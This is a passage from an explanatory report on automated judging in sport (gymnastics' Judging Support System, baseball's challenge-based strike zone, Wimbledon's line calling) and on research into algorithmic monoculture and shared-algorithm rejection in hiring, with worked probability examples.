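| Rotterdam 2026 | All ten | Superior jury; supervisors on all ten |

At first, the superior jury, the senior judges who oversee a competition, could consult JSS in only two situations. One was an inquiry, a coach's formal request to review a gymnast's difficulty score. The other was a blocked score, which officials hold back before publication, for instance because the judges and their supervisor disagree. The jury also had an ordinary video replay system, which the federation had introduced in 2005.

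Fujitsu (2023) called the Antwerp championships the official introduction of the system on all ten apparatus. The jury would consult it only when a score was disputed, so software did not score every routine.

In 2020 the federation came closer to an automated judge when it tested automatic calculation of vault difficulty scores at a competition in Tokyo. Vault is the easiest apparatus for this because the gymnast performs one element, with one value on a published list. A floor routine contains many elements and several ways to combine them, so the system has more chances to misread something.

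The federation's list of milestones records where JSS was used but not how often it was right. An outsider cannot tell from the list whether JSS identified more elements correctly in 2026 than in 2019, or whether it does better than two experienced judges. The federation would need reference scores for difficulty to find out.

### What the system decided in Rotterdam

JSS had no official role in deciding scores at the world championships in Rotterdam, held from 17 to 25 October 2026. World Gymnastics states that the system "does not replace judges and does not make official judging decisions". Life.ru, summarising an interview that federation president Morinari Watanabe gave to The Athletic, also reports that people still gave the final scores.

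The judging panels were the usual ones. World Gymnastics' *54th Artistic Gymnastics World Championships Directives* (2026) had the federation draw the difficulty judges itself and draw the execution judges on site. Supervisors, who each oversee the judging on one apparatus, sat in line with the panels.

These supervisors could now consult JSS on every apparatus. They work alongside the judges during the competition, so a measurement can affect a score before anyone has complained. A supervisor who sees a hip angle on a screen may question a difficulty score that would otherwise have stood. The judges remain free to disagree, but it's hard to defend an impression against a measurement that the federation has described as more accurate than the human eye.

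To measure the system's influence, the federation would need to record the difficulty judges' score before they heard from the supervisor and compare it with the published score. If the two differ on 1% of routines, JSS is a backup that catches occasional errors, but if they differ on 20% and the published score is nearly always closer to the software's, the software is doing much of the judging.

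The change also affects which errors officials find. Coaches make inquiries about their own gymnasts, usually hoping for a higher score, and have no reason to request a review when a gymnast has received too much credit. When JSS served mainly to settle inquiries, officials mostly used it to examine scores that a coach thought were too low. A supervisor can look for errors in both directions, and will find the overly generous scores that coaches did not challenge. This alone could have produced more downgrades in Rotterdam than at earlier championships, even if the software and rules had stayed the same.

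Small changes in difficulty mattered more than usual because the team finals were the first qualifying event for the 2028 Olympics. The top three men's and women's teams earned places.

### The layout and pike downgrades

In a layout somersault the body stays straight, while in a pike it bends at the hips and the legs stay straight. A gymnast who attempts a layout but bends too much gets credit for a pike, which is usually worth less.

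McCharles writes that both positions were judged more severely in Rotterdam, and that gymnasts lost credit for elements that had passed only weeks or months earlier. McCharles calls this unethical and unfair, but says that the software's role is an assumption. The timing fits, since Rotterdam was the first championships where supervisors had JSS on every apparatus, and the system measures hip angles. This evidence is circumstantial, and several other explanations also fit.

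Judges may already have become stricter by themselves. In October 2025, users of the gymnastics forum Gymnaverse were complaining about similar decisions at the Jakarta championships. In *Event (FIG) Scoring Worlds Routines*, one user objects that the difficulty judges treated a gymnast's vault as piked, and asks whether the same panel would have accepted Jordan Chiles's vaults, which won silver in 2022. Fans' memories of old vaults aren't strong evidence, but the complaints show that the dispute began at least a year before Rotterdam. They don't rule out the software as a cause, because supervisors were already trying it on two apparatus in Jakarta and the superior jury could consult it on all ten.

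JSS could also have influenced the judges without anyone consulting it during the competition. World Gymnastics used the system's data to help write its recognition criteria, which it had published by May 2026. A judge who had studied them might apply a stricter limit by eye. In that case the software would be partly responsible for a downgrade even if it never analysed the routine.

The old rule also left room for interpretation. One Gymnaverse user took it to mean that a double layout becomes a pike if most of the somersault shows any bend. Another said that the women's technical committee checks whether the gymnast is bending as she enters the second somersault (*Event (FIG) Scoring Worlds Routines*). A gymnast who stays straight until late in the movement could pass one test and fail the other. The first user also pointed out that the decision is hard to make in real time from a desk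 40 feet away.

Replacing a rough impression with an exact measurement changes scores even when the written limit stays the same. Suppose that the limit is a bend of 30° at the hips, and that judges' estimates of the bend have a standard deviation of 8° around the true value. (These figures are invented.)

| True bend | Chance that a judge gives credit | Exact measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 20° | 89% | Credit |
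| 29° | 55% | Credit |
| 31° | 45% | No credit |
| 40° | 11% | No credit |

If credit is worth 0.2, the scores of gymnasts at 29° and 31° would differ by only 0.02 on average under human judges, but always by 0.2 with exact measurement. The machine applies the rule correctly, but it removes the human error that used to soften the cutoff. In another Gymnaverse thread, *FIG and Fujitsu discuss "Judging Support System"*, a user argues that a gymnast shouldn't lose credit for a turn that is 1% short, and would like smaller steps between deductions. Smaller steps would be sensible for any sport that starts measuring angles, because a large penalty for a one-degree difference did little harm only while nobody could see the difference.

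Noise alone doesn't explain a wave of downgrades, however. In the table, exact measurement gives credit to some gymnasts whom judges would have marked down, and takes it from about as many others. Downgrades would far outnumber upgrades only if judges used to be lenient. If they withheld credit only when the bend looked greater than 45°, a gymnast who bent 35° would have received it 89% of the time, and would now never receive it. Complaints are a poor guide to whether downgrades outnumber upgrades, because gymnasts who gain from a change rarely object to it.

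A fairly simple test could show whether the gymnasts had become worse or the judging had changed. The federation could take the elements that lost credit in Rotterdam, find video of the same gymnasts performing them earlier in the season, and mix the earlier clips with the Rotterdam ones. Difficulty judges would then score them without JSS and without knowing where each clip came from. If they gave both versions the same credit, the judging had changed. The supervisors' records would then show whether the software had prompted each downgrade. Both technical committees were scheduled to meet Fujitsu the day after the championships, which would have been a good time to start.

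Even a correct limit can be introduced unfairly. Gymnasts choose elements months in advance, partly based on what judges have been accepting. If officials wait until the championships that decide Olympic places to apply a limit precisely, they disadvantage gymnasts who relied on the earlier practice. Publishing the criteria in advance helps only if judges apply them the same way at the events before those championships.

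### Fink's critique and Watanabe's aim

Hardy Fink, a veteran international judge of men's gymnastics, attended the Rotterdam championships and was worried by how officials used the Judging Support System (JSS) there. In November 2026 he wrote a long list of concerns and possible improvements, which went to the federation's decision-makers. McCharles (2026) published the critique in *A Cautionary Look at the Fujitsu Judging Support System* and reported that Fink was collecting feedback on it. According to McCharles, Fink wants to align the system with the federation's goals and values, not get rid of it.

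Watanabe hopes to go further and replace human judges entirely. Government Technology traces the project to a joke in 2015, when Watanabe, then head of Japanese gymnastics, told a Fujitsu manager that robots would soon be doing the judging. By 2021 he was saying that the system "may be a substitute for humans in the future" (McCharles, 2021, *Watanabe*). While campaigning for International Olympic Committee president in 2025, he presented AI judging as a matter of fairness and transparency (McCharles, 2025, *Watanabe interview with the IOC*). In November 2026, McCharles (2026, *Watanabe*) quoted him as saying, "Our dream is to have no judges, only computers and AI awarding scores."

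According to Life.ru's summary of his interview with The Athletic, Watanabe hopes to use JSS at the 2028 Olympics in Los Angeles and eventually to automate scoring completely, leaving judges to deal with a few disputed situations. That goal is in tension with the federation's promise, on its own JSS page, to preserve human judgement in all official decisions, although the page describes the present arrangement rather than his long-term plans.

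The first obstacle to using the system at the Olympics is contractual. Watanabe says he tried to introduce it at the Tokyo and Paris Games, but the Swiss company Omega has exclusive rights to Olympic timing and scoring until 2032. *Computerised Gymnastics Judging Scoring* (Allen, Fenton and Parry) had described the system as planned for Tokyo. Its use in Los Angeles therefore depends on an agreement with the Olympic committee and Omega, as well as on how well the technology works.

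Watanabe's main example is the women's floor final at the 2024 Olympics. Jordan Chiles finished fifth, then moved up to third when her team's inquiry added 0.1 to her score. Romania objected that the inquiry had come four seconds after the one-minute deadline. The Court of Arbitration for Sport agreed, and the bronze medal went to Ana Bărbosu. In January 2026 Switzerland's Federal Court sent the case back to the arbitration court to consider new video evidence.

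If a machine had identified every element correctly the first time, the inquiry would have been unnecessary. But the legal dispute was about the deadline, and an automated difficulty score would also need appeals and deadlines unless nobody could question it. The case supports checking difficulty faster and better, but not replacing the execution panel, whose scores weren't in dispute.

Replacing that panel would be the harder test. On men's routines worth 9.5, one judge's typical error is about 0.09. A panel of seven judges would have an error of about 0.034 if their errors were independent, and about 0.05 if the errors had a correlation of 0.2. An otherwise perfect machine would match the independent panel if it got one deduction of 0.1, the smallest possible, wrong in about every nine routines. It would match the correlated panel at one in every four. These figures probably understate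 the judges' error, because they measure distance from the consensus, but they give an idea of how accurate a machine must be on the routines that win medals.

Some of what judges assess may not be measurable in degrees. Kim Tanskanen, a Finnish coach, told Government Technology that the sport needs "a little bit of subjectivity". McCharles would have computers measure height, distance, alignment and angles, and leave artistry to people.

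### Baseball's three strike zones

A baseball umpire calls pitches alone, so automating the job loses none of the benefit of averaging a panel's scores. When a batter lets a pitch go by, the umpire behind home plate calls it a strike if it passed through the strike zone and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

The written rule describes a solid block of space above home plate, which is 17 inches wide. The top is halfway between the batter's shoulders and the top of the trousers, and the bottom is just below the kneecap, both measured in the stance the batter takes to swing. A pitch that touches any part of this block is a strike.

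Baseball umpires have never called the strike zone exactly as it is defined. The zone they call has rounded corners. It grows when the batter has three balls and no strikes, and shrinks when the batter has two strikes and no balls, so umpires tend to avoid the call that would end the batter's turn. Most umpires do this, so it is a shared bias.

The automated system uses a third zone, a flat rectangle above the middle of the plate. It is as wide as the plate and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height, which is 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground for a six-foot batter. A batter who crouches no longer gets a smaller zone, and someone with unusually long legs gets the same zone as anyone else of that height.

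Flattening the zone also changes some calls. A curveball falling at a steep 10° angle drops about 1.5 inches between the front edge of the plate and the middle, so it can touch the bottom of the written zone at the front and still pass below the rectangle at the middle. The league therefore had to choose a definition that cameras could apply to every batter, rather than simply enforce its old rule more strictly, and it tried different versions in the minor leagues first. Gymnastics faces the same choice with the layout, although it is less clear who has made it there.

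Major League Baseball chose to have the system judge only challenged pitches, rather than every pitch, starting with the 2026 season. Only the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call, immediately and without help from the bench. The system's result then replaces the umpire's call. Each team starts a game with two challenges and keeps a challenge that succeeds. A team that has none left when an extra inning begins receives one.

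The league ran its main trial with major-league players in spring training in 2025. Teams made about four challenges a game, each taking about 14 seconds, and won 52% of them. Catchers won 56% of their challenges, batters 50% and pitchers 41%, perhaps because catchers have by far the best view.

Umpires get about 94% of these calls right, measured against the tracking data. With around 150 such calls a game, that leaves about nine mistakes, and challenges at the trial's rate would correct two of them. Players challenge selectively. A challenged call was almost nine times as likely to be wrong as an ordinary one, and teams have good reason to save their challenges for pitches that could decide a game.

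The drawback is that the same game has two strike zones. The umpire's rounded, shifting zone still applies to most pitches, and the rectangle applies to those that somebody disputes. A fully automated zone would be more consistent. Even if it were slightly wrong, it would treat both teams alike, but it would favour some players over others. If the cameras placed every pitch half an inch too high, pitchers who aim for the bottom of the zone would gain strikes all season, and those who aim for the top would lose them.

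### Tennis and the silence at Wimbledon

Tennis had the easiest rule to automate. A ball that touches the line is in, so automation required no new definition. Cameras replaced up to nine line judges per match, who were not a panel in this report's sense because each watched particular lines and nobody averaged their calls.

The average error of Hawk-Eye, the best-known line-calling system, is usually given as 2.6 mm, down from 3.6 mm in an earlier version. If its errors are normally distributed around zero, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.3 mm. A ball that the system places 1 mm outside the line then has about a 38% chance of having touched it. The chance falls to about 6% at 5 mm and about 0.1% at 10 mm.

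The animation shown to spectators draws the ball's mark and the line with sharp edges, so it doesn't show this uncertainty. On the closest balls the system is not much better than chance, but over a match its errors are random and favour neither player. For balls that miss by a few centimetres, which a tired line judge could still call wrongly, the system is very reliable as long as it is running.

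Wimbledon replaced its line judges with an electronic line-calling system for the first time in 2025. On 6 July, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Sonay Kartal on Centre Court, and at 4–4 in the first set she had a point to win the game. Kartal hit a ball that clearly landed long, but the system made no call because part of it was not running. The umpire stopped play and had the point replayed, and Kartal went on to win the game. Pavlyuchenkova won the set and the match.

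The All England Club, which runs the tournament, found that the operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court for one game. The system missed three calls in that time. Nobody had told the umpire about the problem, but he made two of the calls himself. On the third, he stopped play but did not call the ball out, so Pavlyuchenkova had to replay a point she should have won.

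An average error of 2.6 mm describes the system only when it is working. An organiser also needs to know how often part of the system stops and how quickly someone notices. In tennis, a failure is hard to notice because the system makes a call only when a ball is out, so silence can mean either that the ball was in or that the system is off. Players and the umpire can see when a line judge is missing, and the other line judges carry on. The electronic system gave no visible sign that it had stopped, and the remaining human official was expecting it to make the calls.

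The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the ball tracking manually. This dealt with the cause of that failure, but a different error occurred two days later in Taylor Fritz's quarter-final against Karen Khachanov, when the system called a fault in the middle of a rally. It had not detected the start of the point because a ball boy was still crossing the court when Fritz began to serve. The umpire had the players replay the point.

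## What happens when the same judge decides everywhere

Suppose three exam boards offer the same qualification, and each wrongly fails one good candidate in ten. A candidate can submit the same portfolio to all three and needs only one pass. If the boards' errors are independent, all three will fail a good candidate one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the boards all use the same automated judge, this will happen one time in ten.

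The shared judge doesn't make more mistakes. Among 1,000 good candidates, the boards give 300 wrong fails in both cases, but to different numbers of people:

| Wrong fails per candidate | Candidates, independent boards | Candidates, one shared judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 100 |

With the shared judge, more candidates avoid being wrongly failed by any board, but 100 cannot get the qualification at all. An auditor who checked one board at a time would find a 10% error rate either way. The difference appears only when someone links each person's results across boards.

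Real boards usually fall somewhere between making independent errors and making identical ones. If two boards each fail 10% of good candidates and their errors have a correlation of 0.2, both will fail the same good candidate 2.8% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent and 10% if they shared a judge.

### Measuring outcome homogenisation

In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) proposed measuring outcome homogenisation as a ratio. The numerator is the share of people whom every decision-maker fails. The denominator is the share expected if the decisions were independent, which is the product of the separate failure rates. A ratio of 1 means that people fail everywhere as often as chance predicts. For the three boards with a shared judge, the ratio is 0.1/0.001, or 100.

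The highest possible ratio depends on how often the decision-makers fail people. Three employers that use the same algorithm and each reject half their applicants have a ratio of only 0.5/0.125, or 4. So it makes sense to compare ratios only between markets with similar rejection rates and the same number of decision-makers.

A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that the decision-makers share an algorithm, because some applicants are stronger than others. Suppose three employers each reject 20% of strong applicants and 80% of weak ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Each employer then rejects half of all applicants. Even if the employers decide separately, 26% of applicants will still be rejected by all three, about twice the 12.5% that the baseline predicts. Some of these applicants may deserve to be rejected everywhere, such as Bommasani and colleagues' example of someone who wants to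 work as a lawyer but hasn't passed the bar exam. An organiser with reference scores can deal with this by calculating the ratio separately for people of similar quality.

Decision-makers can also fail the same people without using the same algorithm. In an experiment on US census data, Bommasani and colleagues trained three models to predict whether people had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line and whether they had health insurance. The models learned either from the same sample of people or from separate samples. Across this and two other datasets, error rates were almost the same either way, but models that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often. A check by racial group would have missed this in the census data, where the ratio for groups stayed close to 1.

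Sharing a large pretrained model had no such consistent effect. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models built on CLIP, a general-purpose image model, had less homogeneous results than models trained from scratch on those photographs, possibly because the latter had all learned the quirks of one collection. An organiser therefore can't infer how similar two judges' errors are from the components they share, and has to compare their results.

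Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) describes a study of commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. Rival companies' systems all succeeded or all failed on the same item more often than independent errors would predict. When one system improved, it mostly improved on cases that its rivals already got right. Some items are harder than others, which could explain much of this but is unlikely to explain all of it. On 656 images of skin lesions, three models' results were more homogeneous than the baseline for dark skin and slightly less so for light skin, while two dermatologists showed no such difference on the same images.

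### Four million job applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, looked for systemic rejection in real hiring. They obtained records of about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from one vendor, pymetrics, which screens applicants by how they play online games. The games measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks.

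For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 means "do not recommend". In 41.8% of applications, the applicant scored below 0.5. The researchers counted these as rejections because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, too many for anyone to read. They didn't know what the employers decided.

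To find the independence baseline, the researchers multiplied the rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. If three positions reject 30%, 40% and 50% of their applicants, the baseline chance of three rejections is 6%. This is the chance that three different people, one picked at random from each position's applicants, would all be rejected. The researchers then averaged these figures over everyone who had made the same number of applications.

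Systemic rejection was more common than the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied to four positions, the models rejected 10% from all four, and among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4% from all ten. If every position rejected half its applicants independently, the figures would be about 6% and 0.1%. But only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4% is about 21 people. Most applicants (84%) applied only once.

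Pymetrics had only 555 models for the 1,746 positions, so someone who applied for several jobs at one employer could be scored by the same model more than once. Only 42 models served more than one employer, though, and very few people were scored by the same model at two employers. But pymetrics kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so different models were still scoring the same performance. If someone played badly because of a headache, that result could be used in every application they made for most of a year. If each employer had given a new test, the effect of the headache would have been occasion noise, and some of it would have cancelled out.

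The researchers also tested whether people could avoid systemic rejection by applying more widely. They had pymetrics score a random sample of 939 applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant passed at least 52. Since nobody applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to the models that had scored them in real applications and any others that had an applicant in common with these, about 145 models on average. When they drew applications at random from this set, it took 25 for the rate of systemic rejection to fall below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. The 25 is approximate, because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person.

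### The comparison with 108 firms

Bommasani and colleagues applied the same method to an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent 83,000 fictitious résumés to 108 large US companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of those companies probably used screening software, but not all from one vendor. Bommasani's team treated résumés with the same name and personal characteristics as one applicant, and counted an applicant as rejected if the company never got in touch.

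| Applications | Fictitious applicants | Rejected everywhere, baseline | Rejected everywhere, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,105 | 57.7% | 58.2% |
| 4 | 318 | 33.3% | 28.9% |
| 10 | 124 | 6.4% | 3.2% |
| 15 | 375 | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| 20 | 218 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

The observed rates differ slightly from the baseline, but by no more than chance would produce. The researchers suggest that the extra homogeneity may be a distinctive feature of screening by a single vendor.

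This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues deliberately made their résumés equally appealing. Real applicants differ in quality, and those differences can push the rate above the baseline even when employers decide separately. The pymetrics researchers had no independent measure of applicant quality.

Unlike fictitious applicants, real people may also stop applying once they find a job. Those who reach a tenth application would then include many whose first nine failed. The simulation with 939 people avoids this second problem but not the first.

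The study therefore shows that pymetrics applicants got the same result more often than chance predicts, but not how much of this was due to using a single vendor. In an interview with the researchers (Smith, *Q&A*, 2026), Sarah Bana says the paper contains no causal evidence. A stronger test would have several unrelated vendors screen the same real applicants and compare the results with those from several pymetrics models.

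### Racial disparities position by position

The study's findings on race don't depend on the independence baseline. US guidelines treat a selection process as suspect, or as having "adverse impact", if it selects one group at less than four-fifths of the rate of the most-selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions combined, pymetrics passed this test. Its models recommended 52.5% of applications from Black people and 58.3% of those from White people, a ratio of 0.90.

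The guidelines apply to each job separately, however, and the results looked worse when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position:

| Group | Applications recommended | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

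The averages didn't show this because disparities in different jobs can offset each other. Bana's example is a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. If every group had been recommended at the rate of the most-selected group in the affected positions, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have passed.

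The models never received an applicant's race or name, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each one. Bana guesses that some of the behaviour the games measure differs between racial groups. The models also learned from each client's existing workforce, which may not have been diverse. Only about 40% of applicants reported their race, so the study probably missed some affected positions. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it doesn't by itself make an employer's conduct illegal.

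An auditor would have struggled to find any of this if the 156 employers had used unrelated methods. The researchers could follow the same people from one employer to another only because one company held all the records.

### How a more accurate algorithm can lead to worse hires

Employers, too, can lose from sharing an algorithm. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that hire one person each, in random order, from the same candidates. Each firm can use its own recruiter or a shared algorithm. The recruiters' errors are independent, and the algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter. But if both firms use the algorithm, they get the same ranking, and the second firm to hire has to take the next name on the list.

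A small invented example shows how this can go wrong. There are three candidates, two equally good and one poor. The rankings place the poor candidate as follows, with the good ones in random order:

| Position of the poor candidate | Recruiter | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 5% |
| Second | 40% | 50% |
| Last | 40% | 45% |

The algorithm is better for a firm that wants either the top name or the top two. If both firms use it, they hire the first two names on its list, and the poor candidate gets a job 55% of the time.

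If both firms use their own recruiters, the first hires the poor candidate 20% of the time. Otherwise, the second firm's recruiter chooses between the poor candidate and the remaining good one. This recruiter ranks the poor candidate first 20% of the time and second 40% of the time. In half of the cases where the poor candidate is second, the first firm has already hired the candidate ranked first, so the second firm hires the poor one. The second firm therefore picks the poor candidate in 20% + 20% = 40% of the cases where that candidate is still available. Overall, the poor candidate gets a job 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, less often than with the more accurate algorithm.

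Neither firm has a reason to go back to its recruiter. The next table gives a firm's chance of hiring the poor candidate, before it knows whether it will hire first or second:

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 26% | 29% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 14.5% | 27.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival chooses. Both therefore adopt it, and each has a 27.5% chance of a poor hire instead of 26%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can make everyone's journey slower.

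Sharing an algorithm leads to worse hires only under some conditions. In one standard model of ranking errors, the Mallows model, Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that for any level of recruiter accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that makes both firms worse off if they share it. In another, the Plackett–Luce model, sharing a ranking makes no difference. They also found a case with 15 candidates in which a firm does better by sharing its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. If the algorithm is accurate enough, sharing it improves the hires.

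The calculated losses are mostly small. In one example with three candidates, the two hires are together worth about 4% less than if both firms used recruiters. In another with three firms and four candidates, the average value of a hire falls only from 0.552 to 0.551. The loss can be much greater if a bad hire costs more than the person produces, because the hires' total value can then become negative. An employer is unlikely to notice the smaller losses, since its algorithm still performs better than its recruiter in any direct test.

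### Many firms and the shape of the noise

In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg extended the question to markets with many firms. In their model, each candidate has a true value, and a score is that value plus a random error. The outcome must be stable, meaning that no firm and candidate would both prefer each other to what they got. If firms are equally sized and candidates have no common favourite, a stable outcome has a single cutoff. Every firm makes an offer to each candidate who scores above it, and each candidate accepts the offer they like best.

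If all the firms share an algorithm, a candidate has only one score. If every firm has its own, a candidate gets a job as long as their highest score is above the cutoff. One of Peng and Garg's simulations has 25 firms with 500 jobs between them, and 1,000 candidates whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5. Their formulas give these chances of getting a job:

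| True value | One shared algorithm | 25 independent algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 70% | over 99% |

The average value of the people hired is 0.67 with the shared algorithm and almost 0.75, the best possible, with the independent ones. Each independent algorithm is just as inaccurate as the shared one. But the largest of a candidate's 25 errors is nearly always close to +0.5, so almost every candidate gets the same boost, and their highest scores differ mostly because their true values do.

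This works only if very large errors are rare enough, as they are with a normal distribution. Suppose one assessment in a hundred is a wild overestimate that puts anyone, good or bad, at the top. A shared algorithm would overrate 1% of candidates this way. With 100 independent algorithms, 63% of candidates would get at least one such score. If there were jobs for only half the candidates, nearly all the jobs would go to people some algorithm had wildly overrated, and merit would hardly matter. Peng and Garg report that in later work they proved a result of this kind, in which long-tailed errors lead to random matching.

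They also tested the model with census data from Texas. Five firms with 1,000 places each tried to select people whose income was above a set level, using simple models each based on two facts about a person. In 47 of 50 trials, the firms selected more accurately with five different models than when they all shared any one of the five. With California data, this happened in only 19 trials, although the different models were still more accurate than the average shared model in 44.

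Part of this advantage came from information, because five models with different pairs of facts know more about a person than any one of them. Employers who all read the same CV would gain less from using different algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that human recruiters make many of the same errors, such as overrating attractive candidates and underrating those with a foreign accent, which reduces the benefit of having many of them. (A shared algorithm that merged many separate ones could also keep most of the benefit.)

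Candidates can gain from a shared algorithm in other ways. In Peng and Garg's model, everyone the algorithm places above the cutoff gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. Sending more applications makes no difference, because the score is the same at every firm. This removes an advantage that wealthier people often have. US college applicants who applied to 15 or more colleges through the Common Application, a shared form, were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

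### Systemic rejection when the number of jobs is fixed

Creel and Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that one arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person it misjudges. But they consider it morally wrong for one arbitrary rule to exclude that person from a broad range of opportunities, which can happen when many decision-makers use the same algorithm.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* makes a related argument using the philosopher Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a decision that people must get past to reach other opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe when it affects more people and opportunities, and when it controls access more strictly. Pymetrics was a strict bottleneck, since a poor score usually ended an application, but its 156 employers were a small part of the labour market.

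Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people without a job. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without however the firms choose. Rejection by one firm also doesn't mean rejection by all, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the runner-up on the shared list becomes the next firm's first choice.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose nothing is known about the algorithms, so all rankings are equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings. C is left without a job in the two that rank C last, so the probability is one-third.

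With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C goes without a job in two situations:

- Firm 1 ranks A first (two of its six rankings), and Firm 2 ranks B above C (three of its six). This covers 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first, and Firm 2 ranks A above C. This covers another 6 pairs.

The total is 12 of 36, which is again one-third. Separate algorithms don't make C any safer here. They are unlikely to both rank C last, but C can be left without a job without being last on either list. If Firm 1's order is A, C, B and Firm 2's is B, C, A, the firms hire A and B, and C has no job.

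Peng and Garg's cutoff explains how a larger market reaches the same result. Suppose three firms together have jobs for half the candidates, and scores are pure chance. With independent scores, each candidate has three chances to do well, so each firm can accept only about its top 21%, or too many candidates would get offers. With a shared score, each candidate has one chance, so the firms have to accept the top 50% to fill their jobs. Keeping the cutoff the same in both cases would wrongly suggest that sharing increases unemployment.

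The pymetrics results therefore don't show that systemic rejection left more people out of work. If an applicant failed the screening for ten positions, other people may have got those interviews and jobs. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that passing a first screening is worth much to someone who doesn't then get the job. But they acknowledge that the number of jobs filled may not be completely fixed, because firms that all pursue the same few candidates may fail to hire anyone.

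### Who goes without a job, and for how long

Even if the number of people without a job stays the same, a shared algorithm can change which people are left without one. Hedden and Raghavan argue that it isn't clear whether sharing an algorithm makes a whole social group more likely to be left without jobs. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, a shared one will exclude that group, while separate ones might each exclude a different group, so that every group gets some jobs. But if no algorithm is that biased, a shared one can't exclude a whole group, while separate ones still could by chance.

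*Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski, 2022) shows a less obvious way that a group can lose out. Suppose two colleges have places for half of all applicants, who are split equally between two groups. Both groups have the same range of scores at each college, so neither college looks biased. But the colleges assess group 1 independently and group 2 with the same test. An applicant from group 2 who misses the cutoff at one college will also miss it at the other, while an applicant from group 1 could still meet the other college's cutoff.

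To fill their places, both colleges have to set the cutoff at the top 38% of scores, which leaves 62% of group 2 without a place, compared with 38% of group 1. If the colleges assessed everyone independently, half of each group would miss out. An audit of either college alone would find nothing wrong, because each ranks both groups equally. The same could happen in hiring if employers had varied information about most applicants but all had to rely on the same vendor's test for those with little work experience.

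A shared algorithm might also keep rejecting the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm will change its ranking as people gain experience, and that separate algorithms can get stuck too. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its top choice. B has no job, and still has none if both rankings reverse the following year. The example shows that separate algorithms can keep rejecting the same person, but not that this is common. Pymetrics, by contrast, actually reused people's results for 330 days. Long unemployment also makes it harder to get an interview, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so ten people each out of work for a year may be worse off than 120 people each out of work for a month.

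### Medals, places and pass marks

Hedden and Raghavan's reply holds only if the number of places is fixed and anyone who takes one leaves the competition for the rest. Jobs and university places roughly meet both conditions, because firms and universities have limited room and most people can take only one offer.

| What people compete for | Fixed number? | Does a winner leave the competition? | What a shared error can change |
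|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time jobs, university places | Roughly | Yes | Who misses out |
| Medals over a season | Yes | No | Who misses out, and how many people win nothing |
| Exams with a quota for each grade | Yes | Yes | Who gets each grade |
| Exams with a fixed pass mark, licences | No | No | How many people fail everywhere |

Each competition has a fixed number of medals, but the same gymnast can win at several competitions. Suppose three equally good gymnasts compete for one gold medal at each of ten competitions. If independent panels judge the competitions and chance decides each result, each gymnast has a 1.7% chance of winning nothing. If the same automated judge scores all ten and slightly prefers one gymnast's style, that gymnast may win every time while the other two win nothing. Hedden and Raghavan accept this point for film awards, where every jury can honour the same actor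 and a shared ranking would therefore exclude more people. However, they expect that award shows would try to differ from one another to keep their audiences.

Hedden and Raghavan also accept that if every firm hires anyone above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms will lead to more people being hired, but they object that this assumes extra jobs. The objection doesn't apply to pass marks and licences, such as a language certificate or a driving test, because one more pass doesn't take a place from anyone. The same is true of the three exam boards at the start of this section. With independent errors, 1 good candidate in 1,000 fails everywhere, and with a shared judge, 100 do. So 99 more good candidates go without a qualification, and nobody else gains one as a result.

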